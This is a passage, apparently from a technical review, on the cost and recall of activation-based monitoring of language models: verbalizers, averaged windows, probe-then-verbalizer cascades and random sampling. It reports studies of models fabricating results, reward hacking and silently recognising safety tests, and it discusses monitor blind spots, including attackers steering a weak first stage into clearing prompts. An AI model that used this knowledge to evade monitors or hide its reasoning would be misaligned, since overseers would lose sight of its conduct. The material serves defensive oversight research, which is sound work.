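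Selecting positions by chat structure usually produced more on-task explanations, which is a stronger reason to prefer it than the computation it saves. Torrielli and colleagues list as an advantage that it requires no forward pass. This saves little in practice, because an auditor has to run the model anyway to get the activations the verbalizer needs, and could calculate most signals during that same pass.

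Training the ranker also requires generating explanations. For Llama-3.3-70B on OpenPromptInjection, the training labels came from about 101,000 explanations, as many as it would take to explain ten example transcripts in full at one layer. The secret-word ranker needed only about 7,000. Training a ranker makes sense for a team that expects to look for the same threat repeatedly, but probably not for a single investigation.

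An auditor without a trained ranker can start with the token positions that did well in several datasets. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the boundary before the reply and the last part of the input, although the most useful boundary token differs between models. In a conversation with 20 replies and five boundary tokens before each, explaining every boundary token would take 100 explanations. Reading a small random sample early also helps, because it shows how common on-task explanations are. If most of them concern the threat, as in Tensor Trust, a ranker will help little.

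The remaining explanations could cover single tokens or short runs. Four hundred explanations can cover 400 separate tokens or 40 runs of ten neighbouring tokens. Separate tokens give a better chance of finding something relevant, while runs show whether a claim recurs. A reasonable compromise is to explain single tokens first, then use the explanations that are left on the neighbours of any that look suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested this approach, and it would still miss a state like the one in the arithmetic audit unless one of the first readings fell on the answer.

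## Reading many tokens with one explanation

Decoding only selected positions leaves most of a transcript unread. An auditor can also save computation by having each explanation cover several positions. The auditor can average neighbouring activations before explaining them, give the verbalizer a learned summary of earlier positions, or ask an activation oracle one question about a whole sequence. All three methods cover more of the transcript, but the output stays about the same length, so it will leave out more of the input.

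### Averaging a window of activations

Bazzani and Mossing rescale each activation to length 1 and average the results over a window of *w* positions that ends at position *t*:

average = [*u*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − 1) + … + *u*(*t* − *w* + 1)] ÷ *w*

Here *u*(*s*) is the rescaled activation at position *s*. Without the rescaling, the few tokens with very large activations, such as the first token of a text, could dominate the average.

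A standard natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns only from single activations, and an average of several may not resemble any of them. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multiscale NLA on both single activations and averages. Three quarters of its training examples used a window of one position, and the rest used windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions with equal probability. The verbalizer receives layers 8 to 35, as in their multilayer NLA, with a separate average for each layer. The reconstructor rebuilds the average at layer 24.

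The extra training did not seem to make the multiscale NLA worse at reading single tokens. At a width of one, it did about as well as the multilayer NLA on most tests. It was better at revealing secret words, though Bazzani and Mossing can't explain why.

### What an average preserves

Averaging weakens a feature more when fewer positions contain it. In a window of 64 positions, a feature at one position keeps 1/64 of its strength, a feature at 16 keeps a quarter, and a feature at every position keeps all of it.

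Averaging also shrinks the rest of the activation. Suppose a feature contributes a component of length 0.2 to an activation of length 1, and everything else in the activation is unrelated from one position to the next. The rest has a length of about 0.98 at each position, and averaging over 64 positions divides that by √64 = 8, leaving about 0.12. A feature present throughout the window stays at 0.2, which is now larger than the rest. A feature present at only one position falls to 0.003, about a fortieth of the rest, so a verbalizer would probably not mention it. Real activations from the same passage have a lot in common, such as the topic, so the rest would shrink less than in this example.

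Bazzani and Mossing found both effects in Qwen3-8B. In models trained to hint at a secret word, recovery of the word fell steadily as the window widened. The explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so a wider window mostly added positions with little information about it.

By contrast, widening the window at first made fabrication easier to detect. The researchers wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that Qwen3-8B could not complete because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented the missing value without disclosing it. They then explained windows centred on the invented value, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each explanation indicated a fabrication, for example by mentioning "mock license records". The share of explanations that indicated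 one rose with the width until the window outgrew the fabricated passage, then fell. Explanations of single activations were about equally likely to mention the invention anywhere in the passage, so averaging strengthened the signal until unrelated text entered the window. On transcripts without a fabrication, the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of explanations.

This result probably overstates what an auditor would achieve, because the researchers knew where the fabrication was and centred the window on it. An auditor who divides a transcript into fixed windows will sometimes split the passage between two of them. If the split falls in the middle of a 16-token passage, each 64-token window contains only eight of its tokens, and the signal keeps an eighth of its strength instead of a quarter. Starting a new window every 32 tokens would fit any passage of up to 32 tokens inside at least one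 window, but would double the number of explanations. The fabrication scores also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLA designs.

Multiscale training reduces the damage from wide windows. At these widths, the multiscale NLA was better than the multilayer NLA at recovering secret words and at mentioning a concept the researchers had inserted at the window's first position.

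Auditors seldom know in advance how many tokens carry a feature. Torrielli and colleagues found a secret word in the explanation at 14 to 27% of positions. If those positions were evenly spread, a window of 64 tokens would contain 9 to 17 of them, so averaging would dilute the feature much less than if only one token carried it. But in the audit with the rigged tool, the signs of deception appeared at the answer and not before it, and averaging is poorly suited to a state that brief.

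### The cost of windows

Averaging takes almost no computation, so the total depends on the number of explanations. The table assumes one layer of the example transcript, non-overlapping windows and 130 tokens per explanation. The last two columns show the most strength a feature can keep.

| Window | Explanations | Computation relative to processing the transcript | Feature at one position | Feature at 16 neighbouring positions |
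|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 33 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 16 | 625 | 8.1 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 64 | 157 | 2.0 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 256 | 40 | 0.5 | 1/256 | 1/16 |

With windows of 64 tokens, the auditor uses about two forward passes of computation per transcript token. A person could read the 157 explanations in about an hour, compared with 65 hours for all 10,000. The service with a million such transcripts a day would need about 330 H100s instead of about 21,000. In a reinforcement-learning run that takes four passes per token, explaining every window would add about 50% to the computation, instead of multiplying it by more than 30. That is still a lot of extra computation, but a developer could plausibly do it for part of a run.

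An auditor could also combine windows with single tokens. In the conversation with 20 replies, explaining the 100 boundary tokens separately and averaging all the activations in windows of 64 tokens would take 257 explanations, or 3.3 times the computation of the transcript. The boundary explanations would cover the place where the secret words were easiest to find, while the windows would cover longer passages such as fabrications. This combination is untested, and the public NLA for Llama-3.3-70B was trained on single activations, so an auditor should first test the NLA on averages from cases where the answer is known.

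### A learned summary of earlier positions

A plain average gives every position equal weight. Bazzani and Mossing also tried attention pooling, which learns how to weight them. The verbalizer receives the activation at the current position in full, together with one extra vector that summarises the layer-24 activations at all earlier positions. The software computes that vector in three steps:

1. It multiplies each earlier activation by a learned matrix and takes the cosine similarity between the result and the current activation.
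2. It multiplies the similarities by a learned constant, τ, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. A larger τ concentrates the weight on the best matches.
3. It multiplies each earlier activation by a second learned matrix and adds up the results according to their weights.

These weights can preserve a feature that a plain average would lose. Suppose τ is 10, one earlier position has a similarity of 0.9, and 9,998 others have a similarity of 0.1. The matching position receives about 23% of the weight, compared with 0.01% in a plain average. But the match depends on the current activation, so an earlier state that has little to do with the current token receives almost no weight.

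The summary adds one slot to the 28 that the multilayer input takes up in the verbalizer's prompt, so it increases the computation for an explanation by less than 1%. For a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, multiplying every activation by the two matrices would add about 0.2% to the computation needed to process the transcript.

Attention pooling was better than the multilayer NLA at revealing when a book was written, and the two were roughly equal on the other tests. The summary may have helped with dating books because the evidence builds up from vocabulary and style over a whole passage. As with the multilayer NLA, the training objective may limit the gain, because the reconstructor still rebuilds only the current activation.

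Attention pooling therefore covers a text's tokens less well than averaging does. It gives each explanation more context, but an auditor who explains one position in 64 can't assume that the explanations describe the 63 positions in between.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested a simpler design, in which the verbalizer receives the activations from 12 consecutive positions in separate slots and the reconstructor rebuilds the last one. It too did better on the dates of books and showed no clear difference elsewhere. Its explanations copied much more of the original text, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying is an effective way to earn the reward, since a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Judging by the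 test scores, the researchers don't think the copying currently does much harm, but copied text adds nothing for an auditor who already has the transcript.

### One question about a sequence of activations

An activation oracle processes its placeholder tokens like any other prompt, with one forward pass per token, and then writes a short answer. A question about all 10,000 activations in one layer of the example transcript would take about 10,000 passes for the placeholders and a few dozen for the question and answer. If the oracle is as large as the target model, this is about as much computation as processing the transcript once. Reading the placeholders is faster than writing explanations because the GPU can process them together.

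Splitting the activations across several prompts takes more computation, because the oracle has to process the question and write an answer for each one. These figures assume 34 tokens for everything except the placeholders.

| Activations per prompt | Prompts | Forward passes | Relative to processing the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 350,000 | 35 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 44,000 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 200 | 16,800 | 1.7 |
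| 10,000 | 1 | 10,034 | 1.0 |

Further questions about the same activations can take much less computation, because Karvonen and colleagues put the placeholders before the question, so the software can reuse the placeholders' keys and values. After the first question about all 10,000 activations, each new question would take about 35 passes. A hundred questions would bring the total to about 1.35 times the computation of the transcript.

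The cheapest option in the table is also the least certain to work, because oracles are trained on much shorter inputs. Most of the multi-token training examples that Karvonen and colleagues used contained at most 50 activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes tests with only the last ten positions of a prompt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the layer 18 activation from every input token, but success on a short prompt doesn't show that an oracle can find one relevant activation among 10,000. Prompts of 50 activations are closer to the training data and also show roughly where in the transcript an answer comes from.

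### Single tokens or full sequences

Karvonen and colleagues compared using the full sequence of activations with using the activation at one well-chosen token. The full sequence worked better for recovering a hidden instruction, a user's gender and facts about invented people. The secret word was again an exception, and the activation at the start of the assistant's turn worked better. Using that activation raised accuracy on the secret word from 4.4% to 21.6% for an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions. They recommend the full sequence as a default because an auditor without known answers has no easy way to find the best token.

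Input length also matters for questions about a model's reasoning. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. They also found that the number of details oracles invented fell roughly linearly as the number of activations grew.

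Part of this improvement may come from the text. With enough activations, an oracle can reconstruct what the model was reading and answer from that, a shortcut called text inversion. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues used mostly single activations in their classification training. A simple way to check for text inversion is to give a language model only the text and ask it the same question. In the test by Bauer and colleagues, the oracle needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and it did better with 50.

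In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an activation oracle did worse than a more capable language model that read only the text. Both answered yes-or-no questions about finished transcripts from Qwen3.6-27B, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. The oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, and the text-only model reached 0.828. Training Qwen itself to answer such questions in a separate role gave the best result, 0.907. Because the question comes after the transcript, Qwen can use attention to draw on its own state at every layer and position, so it needs no placeholders. The tests cover only one model, and the training also changed how that model behaved as an assistant.

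All these methods depend on a question chosen in advance, so someone who asks whether the model cheated won't necessarily learn that it suspected it was being tested. An open question partly avoids this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the differences between the activations of an original and a fine-tuned model at the first ten tokens and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. Its answers helped an AI agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as an earlier, specialised method. A short answer can give a general description of ten positions, but it can mention only a few things about 10,000. When the auditor doesn't know what to look for, 157 explanations of averaged windows are likely to be more informative, but they take about twice the computation.

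## Using cheap detectors to trigger costly explanations

An auditor who knows what to look for can run a probe on every token and explain only the activations it flags. This is called a cascade. A monitor that needs little compute checks everything and selects what a monitor that needs more will examine. The first stage can be a linear probe or a classifier that uses SAE features. The second can be a verbalizer or a text monitor, which is a language model that evaluates the text of the flagged conversation.

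### Expected cost and recall

A probe gives each position a score, and the cascade flags the positions that score above a threshold. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per position, flags a share *f* of positions, and the second stage costs *c*₂ per flagged position, then

expected cost per position = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a two-stage monitor in the same way. They define *f* as the share of harmless inputs that reach the second stage, because they assume harmful inputs are a negligible part of real traffic.

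To count as found, a state has to get through both stages. The probe must flag it, and the explanation must then show it:

recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the share of true cases that the probe flags, and *r*₂ is the share of those flagged cases that the verbalizer shows.

Suppose a probe on layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B flags 1% of all positions, including 90% of those with the state the auditor wants to find. The verbalizer shows the state in 80% of these flagged cases. At 130 passes per explanation, and with almost nothing to pay for the probe, the results are:

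- cost = 0.01 × 130 = 1.3 forward passes per token
- recall = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

For the example transcript, the auditor would generate 100 explanations instead of 10,000. The service with a million such transcripts a day would need about 210 H100s for the explanations instead of 21,000. The three percentages are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

The auditor has to measure *r*₂ on flagged cases because the same cases may be easy for both stages. Suppose the probe flags 90 of 100 true cases. The verbalizer shows 72 of those 90 but only 4 of the 10 that the probe missed, so its recall on all 100 is 76%. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.76 would give a combined recall of 68%, when the correct figure is 72%. The estimate would instead be too high if the probe tended to flag cases that the verbalizer describes badly.

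The 72% is also a per-position figure. If the misses were independent, the cascade would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.28³) of detecting a state at least once when it lasts for three positions. But neighbouring activations are similar, so a probe that misses one will often miss the others too.

### False positives and the size of the bill

A monitor's false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a case that lacks the property. When the property is rare, nearly all flags are false positives, so the FPR largely determines how much compute goes to explaining flagged cases. If 10 of the 10,000 positions in the example transcript contain the state, the probe flags 9 of those and 91 that don't contain it.

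The second stage can remove most of those mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly finds the state in 1% of explanations of positions that lack it. Explaining the whole layer would produce about 100 false alarms, while the cascade would produce about one but with somewhat lower recall.

The cost rises in proportion to the flagged share.

| Share of positions flagged | Passes per token, 130-token explanations | Passes per token, 500-token explanations |
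|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 13 | 50 |

Operators choose the threshold on calibration data, and the flagged share can be much larger in use. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for several monitors of Qwen2.5-32B, then tested them on new replies. A probe that averaged activations, with a target of 5%, flagged 19% of safe replies. A rolling-average probe with a target of 1% flagged 6.8%. Text monitors also missed their targets, though by less. At a target of 1%, Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety model, flagged 2.1%, and a text monitor the researchers trained flagged 0.2%.

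If the second stage uses most of the compute, flagging seven times as much traffic as planned makes the cascade use about seven times as much compute. An operator can prevent this by first measuring what share of ordinary traffic gets flagged, or by capping the number of explanations and generating them for the highest-scoring traffic first.

High recall is hard to achieve at a low FPR. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the example model, Llama-3.3-70B, to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on several other datasets, mostly written by people. At an FPR of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. These figures count whole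 conversations, so they don't give the recall of a probe that flags single positions, but they suggest that 90% recall with 1% flagged is an optimistic assumption for data unlike the training set.

McKenzie and colleagues found that the probes detected many more cases at a false positive rate of 20 to 40%. They consider such rates acceptable when a flag only triggers a further check. That is reasonable if the check is a text monitor, but sending 20 to 40% of positions to a verbalizer would take 26 to 52 passes per token.

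### Combining token scores

A monitor that judges a whole conversation must combine the scores of its tokens. How it combines them matters most when the evidence is a small part of a long text. Suppose the probe scores every token in a harmful 20-token passage 1 and every other token in the example transcript 0. In a second, harmless transcript, a single token scores 1.

| Rule | Score with the harmful passage | Score with one stray token |
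|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Highest single token | 1 | 1 |
| Highest exponential moving average | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| Highest mean of ten neighbouring tokens | 1 | 0.1 |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes a harmful passage, while taking the maximum cannot distinguish the passage from a single stray token with a high score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an exponential moving average (EMA) as a compromise. At each token, the EMA adds half of the new score to half of the previous average, so it rises quickly during a harmful passage but only halfway to the score of one stray token.

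Rules based on a maximum also raise more false alarms as texts get longer. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stray high score, a transcript of 264 tokens would have a 2.6% chance of containing at least one, and a transcript of 10,000 tokens would have a 63% chance.

Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token instead of following a fixed rule. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, attention probes and two rules that use every token performed best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A probe on the last token alone consistently performed badly.

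The best rule also depends on when the monitor has to decide. On complete replies, Guan and colleagues got their highest probe AUROC, 0.982, by averaging. The rolling-average probe was better for warnings during generation, catching 91% of harmful replies and raising an alarm on 1.7% of safe ones. Half of its detections came within the first 14% of the reply. Qwen3Guard caught 95% of harmful replies and detected them earlier, but it raised alarms on 5.8% of safe ones.

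Newer designs combine layers as well as tokens. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for sabotage and deception that read activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at every token in the last user and assistant turns. The largest probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

A cascade that ends in a verbalizer has to select which activation to explain, so a single score for the conversation isn't enough. Rules based on a maximum score identify a token or a short window, but if the rule uses an average, the software also has to keep the scores of individual tokens.

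An SAE-based monitor illustrates the difference. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained SAEs on several layers and a linear classifier on each layer's features. The classifiers estimate the probability of reward hacking at every token. The researchers then average the estimates over tokens and layers to reach one verdict per reply. Compared with GPT-4o's judgements of the replies, the verdicts had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95 on models trained on mixtures of honest and reward-hacking examples. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

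Averaging the individual estimates hides when signs of reward hacking appear. In a Llama model, the signs were strongest early in the written reasoning, while in a Qwen model they grew towards the end. A first stage that read only the opening of each reply would therefore suit the Llama model better.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

The most detailed results on long texts come from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, so they trained most probes on short prompts and tested whether those probes also worked on long ones. Each long prompt contained a short request and a large amount of computer code, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

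| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

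On short prompts, the monitors performed fairly similarly. On long ones, the averaging monitor missed nearly every attack, while the exponential moving average (EMA) monitor found the attacks but flagged more than an eighth of the harmless prompts. The design the researchers chose calculates an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It largely avoided both problems without being trained on long prompts.

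That probe was weaker when attackers disguised their requests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes followed by text monitors

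Kramár and colleagues then combined the chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The cascade treats prompts with low scores as harmless and those with high scores as attacks, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to Flash. This changes the recall formula, because the probe alone decides the clearest cases:

recall = share of attacks above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × *r*₂

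For instance, if 50% of attacks score above the upper threshold, 40% score between the two thresholds, and the text monitor catches 80% of those, the recall is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 82%. However, the text monitor can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms, because inputs above the upper threshold are flagged without it.

Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The two figures may come from different settings, since sending 8% of equally long prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The researchers caution that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for better accuracy.

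Adding a weaker monitor before a stronger one can give better results than using the stronger one alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in some of their cascades and think it happens because the two monitors make different mistakes. With a low threshold, the first stage discards many inputs that the second would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly.

McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a text monitor, and averaged the two scores. A trained 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well reading only 40% of conversations as it did reading all of them without a probe. Half of the conversations in their test data were high-stakes, so a score near the median indicated uncertainty. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the median conversation would be too, so an operator would need a different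 rule for choosing which conversations to send to the monitor.

### Comparing monitors at equal cost

A probe that reuses existing activations is cheaper than any text monitor of useful size. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model monitor, and McKenzie and colleagues put theirs at about a millionth. A fair comparison at equal cost is therefore between running a small text monitor on everything and running a probe on everything plus a larger text monitor on a selection.

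Cunningham, Peng and colleagues made this comparison for requests about biological weapons. They could not publish the real costs for Anthropic's models, so they used illustrative ones. An EMA probe that cost 0.1% as much as running the main model performed better than a text classifier that cost 2%, but worse than one that cost 9%. A probe that averaged activations did worse than even their smallest classifier, which cost 0.6%.

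They then used each monitor as the first stage before their largest classifier. At every compute budget, the probes were better first stages than the small text classifiers. The two best cascades used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the largest classifier on everything, without a significant loss of performance. One began with the EMA probe. The other began with a copy of the main model whose last layer the researchers had retrained, and it generally performed better when the budget exceeded 5% of the largest classifier's compute.

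McKenzie and colleagues found smaller savings. When the text monitor was better than the probe, adding the probe usually gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost. No cascade outperformed running their best text monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt, on everything. Guan and colleagues also found text monitors more accurate than probes on complete replies, with an AUROC of 0.996 for Qwen3Guard and 0.982 for the best probe. An operator who can afford to run a strong text monitor on all traffic is therefore unlikely to catch more with a probe cascade.

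### Probes that spend more on harder inputs

The first stage can itself be a cascade. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that depend on products of two or more entries of the activation:

score = linear probe + second-order term + third-order term + …

Training fits one term at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the software can stop after any term and still have a working classifier. After each term, the software turns the score into a probability. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it stops if the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9 and otherwise calculates the next term.

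The researchers tested this on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. In some models, the extra terms raised accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for particular kinds of harm. Stopping early performed about as well as calculating every term and took only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

Even the full classifier takes little computation compared with a verbalizer. In the compressed form that Oldfield and colleagues use, a term with 64 components takes about as much computation as 64 linear probes, or less than a hundred-thousandth of a forward pass of Llama-3.3-70B. An auditor could use a linear probe to flag 5% of positions, then use the extra terms to narrow that to 1% before generating any explanations. The total computation would still be about 1.3 forward passes per token, and recall might be higher than if a linear probe flagged 1% directly.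 This is untested because the researchers averaged each prompt's activations into one vector rather than scoring single tokens.

### What developers report using

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse for cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. But the results for the probe-and-Flash cascade come from test datasets.

Anthropic's published design goes further by combining the stages. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked all traffic with text classifiers, which added 23.7% to the computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first tried a cascade of two language models. The first model used about a third as much computation as the second and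 passed about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the second model on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share they report.

They then replaced the first model with a linear probe. According to United Nations University's summary of the work, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the second stage takes as much computation as before, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The second stage averages the probe's score with that of a text classifier, because the two pick up different signals. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

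Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting the replies, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. People also spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and none found one method that got detailed answers to all the test questions about weapons. This is better evidence than most probe studies offer, because the attackers were targeting the monitor itself. However, the evidence covers one kind of misuse, and both companies' systems screen for harmful requests and replies, not for hidden motives in the model.

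### Replacing the text monitor with a verbalizer

None of these studies sends flagged activations to a verbalizer.

| Study | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Probe | Text monitor |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe | Text monitor |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Probe or small classifier | Text classifier |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Probe | Text classifier combined with a probe |
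| Oldfield and colleagues | Linear probe | Further terms of the same probe |
| Guan and colleagues | Probes and text monitors, compared separately | None |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | SAE-based classifier | None |

Their savings and recall figures don't carry over to verbalizers, partly because verbalizers use far more compute. A text monitor as large as the target takes about one pass per token to process a conversation and generates very little text. Checking 10% of transcripts with it adds about 0.1 passes per token, while explaining 10% of positions with a verbalizer adds 13. A verbalizer therefore needs a far more selective first stage.

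The second stages also do different jobs. A text monitor can assess the whole conversation and may recognise an attack even if the probe flagged it for the wrong reason. A verbalizer describes one activation and may omit the property that the probe detected. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that linear classifiers could still identify a hidden concept from the target model's activations when activation oracles failed to report it. In such a case, *r*₁ would be high and *r*₂ low, and the explanations would not reveal the problem.

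The two stages may also need different layers. McKenzie and colleagues' probe reads layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, while the public natural language autoencoder reads layer 53. The cascade could flag a token at layer 31 and explain it at layer 53, but the state the probe detected might no longer be readable there. An auditor should therefore measure *r*₂ with the same pair of layers that the cascade uses.

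Flags often come in runs, so explaining only the highest-scoring position in each run can reduce computation further. If the 100 flagged positions in the example transcript formed ten runs of ten, this would take only ten explanations, or 0.13 passes per token. The software can save each flagged activation as the model runs to avoid a replay. At layer 53, 100 activations take up 1.6 MB.

### States that the probe cannot recognise

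The greatest weakness of a cascade is that the second stage never checks inputs that the first stage clears. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers can bypass a misuse monitor's stronger model if they get the weak first stage to confidently classify a prompt as harmless. McKenzie and colleagues note that blind spots are also a risk without an attacker, if developers overlook a relevant concept.

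In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected switches of language, for example, a probe for deception would not have been especially likely to flag the positions where the explanations mentioned the other language. If it flagged 1% of positions, and its flags were unrelated to the state being sought, *r*₁ would be 1%, and a verbalizer with 80% recall would give a total recall of 0.8%.

Adding probes helps detect properties that someone has thought to look for, but the false positives add up. Ten independent probes that each flag 1% of positions would together flag about 9.6%, which raises the compute to 12 passes per token. Keeping the total near 1% would require stricter thresholds, which would make each probe miss more true cases.

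For properties nobody has thought of, a partial remedy is to send a random share of the unflagged positions to the verbalizer as well. If that share is *q*, the formulas become:

- cost = *c*₁ + [*f* + *q*(1 − *f*)] × *c*₂
- recall = [*r*₁ + *q*(1 − *r*₁)] × *r*₂

The second formula assumes that the verbalizer works equally well on flagged and unflagged cases. In the running example, also running the verbalizer on a random 1% of unflagged positions doubles the compute to about 2.6 passes per token, but raises recall for the state the probe was built to find only from 72% to 72.1%.

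Random readings are more likely to reveal an unrecognised state if it occupies more of the transcript. If it is present at only one position, they will reveal it in about one of every 125 transcripts that contain it. If it is present at 200 positions, they will reveal it at least once with a probability of about 80% (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰), provided that the verbalizer's misses are independent. Whoever judges the random explanations must look for anything unusual, because a judge that checks only for the probe's property would also miss the new state.

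## What a clean result from partial reading shows

Auditors can also use random readings without a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, which matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. In many transcripts, none of the sampled explanations mentioned a test. How much such a clean result shows depends on how many positions the auditor read, how the auditor chose them, and how reliably an explanation mentions a test when the model has recognised one.

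### Anthropic's measurement of evaluation awareness

For each transcript, the team drew 50 random tokens from the model's responses in any turn, excluding tool calls. An NLA generated an explanation of the activation at each token, and a language model judge decided whether the explanation showed that the model was aware of being evaluated. One positive explanation was enough to flag the transcript. A separate judge checked whether the model's own text mentioned a test.

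The hard part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a test-like task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness of being tested, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not.

The team applied this to seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. The flagged share exceeded 5% on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten the model's text contained no mention of a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

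For comparison, the team also read 50 transcripts from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The procedure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so this control alone barely separates the 16% result from noise. The rate on claude.ai suggests a lower floor, at least for ordinary chat.

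Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the team tested the measurement by changing conditions that should affect it. They altered the model's activations to make a test seem more or less likely, and the flagged share moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The share fell or stayed the same each time, although several differences were within noise.

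The blackmail evaluation gave a less reassuring result. In it, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. This was the only evaluation in which the model's text mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. But the NLA readings flagged fewer transcripts than the number that mentioned a test, so they must have missed some that anyone could find by reading the text.

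Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this happened because they read only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, and the model stated its suspicion in a small part of it. They also found that explanations of tokens right next to the statement did not mention a test. They say it is arbitrary to flag a transcript based on any one of 50 readings, and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

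### The chance of missing every relevant position

Suppose a transcript has *T* positions, the state is present at *K* of them, and the auditor reads *n* different positions at random. The first reading misses the state with probability (*T* − *K*)/*T*. If it does, *T* − *K* − 1 of the remaining *T* − 1 positions lack the state, and so on. The chance that every reading misses is the product

(*T* − *K*)/*T* × (*T* − *K* − 1)/(*T* − 1) × … × (*T* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*T* − *n* + 1)

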